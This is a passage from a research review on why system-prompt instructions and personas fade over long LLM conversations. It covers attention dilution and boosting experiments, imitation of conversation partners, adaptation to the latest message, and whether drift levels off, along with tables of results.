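This share approaches one half as the context grows. A 100-token prompt gets 53% of the attention in a 1,000-token context and 50% in a 10,000-token context, compared with 10% and 1% without the boost. At $s = 0.5$ it gets 26% and 9%, which is close to what split-softmax gives it with $k = 0.5$. Unlike split-softmax, Xiang's method does not boost the first token, so it does not strengthen the attention sink.

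The next table shows the effect on trained Pythia-160m. The placebo boosts an equally long stretch of text immediately after the prompt, instead of the prompt itself.

| Strength $s$ | Last-layer exponent, prompt boosted | Perplexity | Last-layer exponent, placebo | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
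| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

The boost slowed the fading far more than the placebo did. The placebo had some effect too, probably because the tokens right after the prompt relay its influence. When Xiang tuned a separate strength for each head, the offset stopped fading and grew slightly, but perplexity rose by at least 140%.

Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these models. The evidence is good but incomplete, since a strong enough boost might preserve a prompt's trace regardless of what caused the fading. The untrained models provide separate evidence that dilution is also sufficient. Their attention is nearly uniform and they have learned nothing from text, yet the trace still fades roughly as a power law.

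### From a trace to an instruction

A trace of the instruction in the internal state does not guarantee that the model follows it, so Xiang also tested chat versions of the Qwen models with the instruction to answer only in French. In single replies of 2,048 tokens, the 0.5-billion-parameter model stayed in French for the whole reply in 31% of cases without a boost and 94% with $s = 0.5$. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost. A constant boost with the same average size worked just as well on the larger model.

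The main side effect was echoing, in which a model writes about its instruction instead of just following it. In the larger model, the share of replies whose second half discussed the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The test probably exaggerates echoing, because it forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. The constant boost caused less echoing here. The small rise in perplexity was measured in Pythia-160m, so there are no figures for both the benefit and this side effect in the same model.

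In Xiang's eight-turn conversations, the user kept asking in English for the next chapter of a story, and replies could end naturally. Growing and constant boosts kept the model in French about equally often. Late replies showed no extra echoing of the instruction. The constant boost caused more echoing in the first reply, with 12.9 words about the instruction per 1,000 at the higher strength, compared with 8.6 for the growing boost. Boosted replies were about 10% shorter.

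The two boosts were too similar for a fair comparison, because even at the higher strength of 0.25, a tenfold increase in context length raises the growing bias by only 0.58.

Xiang also let the models write freely after different prompts and trained a simple classifier to tell the prompts apart from a few words of the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a different genre. It could still identify the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where chance is 50%. Yet when both prompts preceded the same text, the trace of the language faded about as fast as that of a single word.

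The language evidently survived because each new word followed text already in that language. This test used only three pairs of prompts per model, but it suggests that an instruction can also keep its influence through the replies it has already shaped.

### The model's own replies as examples

Earlier replies can weaken an instruction too. In the two-turn conversations of *IHEval*, adherence to the system prompt's rule was about 20 points lower when the model's stored first reply had broken it. The conversations were otherwise similar, so dilution cannot explain the gap.

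Old replies also cause errors in ordinary use. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to examine 150 real conversations and found that models relied too heavily on their own earlier replies in about 14% of turns. In one case, a user added a new location to a story and the model confused it with an earlier one. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) explains that such errors occur because each reply contains the model's interpretation of the task at that point, and the interpretation stays in the context after the user has corrected it. The paper cites an experiment in which leaving out the model's replies recovered much of the lost accuracy.

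Deleting replies also shortens the context, so the improvement could come partly from less dilution of attention. Deleting them would remove good examples too, which could hurt a persona that the model had been playing well.

### The other speaker and the latest message

Models also imitate their conversation partners. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 2,500 conversations between AI agents with assigned roles, mostly in business transactions. Depending on the model and the setting, agents dropped their role and mirrored their partner in up to 70% of conversations, typically after seven or more turns. Reasoning models did so in 32.8% of conversations, and more reasoning effort did not lower the rate. Requiring structured replies cut the rate to 9%. This fits Luo and Laban's finding that clearer speaker labels reduce drift even when the words stay the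 same.

A related possibility is that models adapt to whatever the user has just said. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured this in three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The axis in the title is the difference between a model's average internal state when it acts as the default assistant and when it plays other characters. In conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when a simulated user wanted help with coding or writing, but moved away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or asked whether the AI was conscious.

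The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. So the models were mainly responding to the current message, with little sign of steady drift. They had no system prompt, so lost attention to one cannot explain this kind of drift.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of content from that of length. They gave models either part of a real coding session or meaningless filler with the same number of characters and turns, then asked an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best. A model typically replied that it had no preferences after the filler, but might choose Python after the coding session. A judge model scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answers matched the usual assistant style,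 and scores in the two conditions differed by at least 0.3 points for 17 of 23 models.

So length alone does not explain the shift. Competition for attention might still explain it, because real text probably attracts more attention than filler, just as coherent text displaced Xiang's prompts faster than shuffled sentences did. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Across 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the average difference was only 0.165 points, and its direction varied between five judge models.

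### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level. At each turn, they measured how far a model's next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, which had the user's goal and the same conversation. They tested three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in conversations of about ten turns, and modelled the change in this distance $D$ as

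$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}$$

If $b$ is negative, the distance tends to return to an equilibrium at $-a/b$. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated equilibrium was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7.

A negative $b$ is weak evidence of a force that pulls the model back. Even if $D$ only fluctuates around a constant average, a lower value usually follows a high one, which also makes $b$ negative. The measure would also miss any drift that affected GPT-4.1 equally.

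Dilution would also produce a rough levelling off over a short conversation. With an exponent of 0.6 and turns of equal length, the prompt's trace shrinks by 34% between turns 1 and 2 but by less than 6% between turns 10 and 11. After the first few turns, this decline would be hard to distinguish from a plateau.

Leins and colleagues found no plateau in their student role-play. The symptom score fell quickly at first and then by about 2.4 points every four turns until the conversation ended at turn 28. They suggest that users in task-oriented conversations keep mentioning the goal, whereas the friend in their role-play never restated the persona. In Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, the shift was already present at the first measurement and then weakened slightly. These studies measured different things, possibly even different kinds of drift.

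### Knowing the persona and acting on it

The reminders in the student role-play also provide evidence about what causes the drift. The two-sentence reminder only told the model to remember the persona, without repeating any details, yet it slowed the decline, so the model must still have been able to use the original description. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better, and for the persona with milder symptoms, only the full description had a clear effect.

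The corrections written for each situation did far better than either. Leins and colleagues suggest that drift is partly a failure to turn a remembered description into behaviour that suits the situation. The result is hard to interpret because the monitor also received recent ratings on the same symptom scale that measured success. If Leins and colleagues are right, extra attention to the original description would help less than advice on how to apply it.

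A model's default behaviour can also override a persona before any conversation begins. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (November 2026), Chu, Pong and colleagues tested personas based on survey respondents, some of whom held views unusual for people like them. Three small models, given only the persona and a question, each scored 13.8% on the political questions, which suggests they gave the same default answers. Training extra components to represent each persona raised Llama 3.1 8B's average over seven topics from 28.8% to 40.7%. Chu and colleagues blame both the models' prior expectations and the influence of recent text, but they did not measure attention.

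*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes the similar idea that, in long conversations without a human partner, a model's character settles into the mode that training reinforced most.

### What each explanation predicts

These explanations lead to different expectations about attention steering.

| Main cause of drift | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
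| Dilution of the prompt | Restoring the prompt's share restores adherence, and a growing boost wins in long conversations | Boosts raised adherence, but growing and constant boosts did about equally well over eight turns |
| Imitation of the other speaker | Clearer roles help even if attention to the prompt stays low | Speaker labels and structured replies helped, but the studies did not test steering |
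| Adaptation to the latest message | The strength needed depends on the message more than on the turn number | Topic mattered in models without a system prompt, but the steering prediction is untested |
| The model's own replies as examples | Steering from the first turn beats steering that begins after a slip | Removing old replies helped, but the timing of steering is untested |
| Defaults, or trouble applying the persona | Extra attention adds little | Split-softmax barely helped a small model that already gave its system prompt 82% of its attention |

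SpotLight came closest to testing the first prediction in dialogue, but guaranteeing the instructions a minimum share of attention removed only about half of the decline over five turns.

A better test would start from a long conversation in which a persona has faded and compare the model's next reply under four conditions. The first would leave the conversation unchanged, and the second would restore the system prompt's share of attention to its first-turn level. The third would replace the model's out-of-character replies with in-character ones of the same length, and the fourth would make both changes. None of these studies made that comparison.
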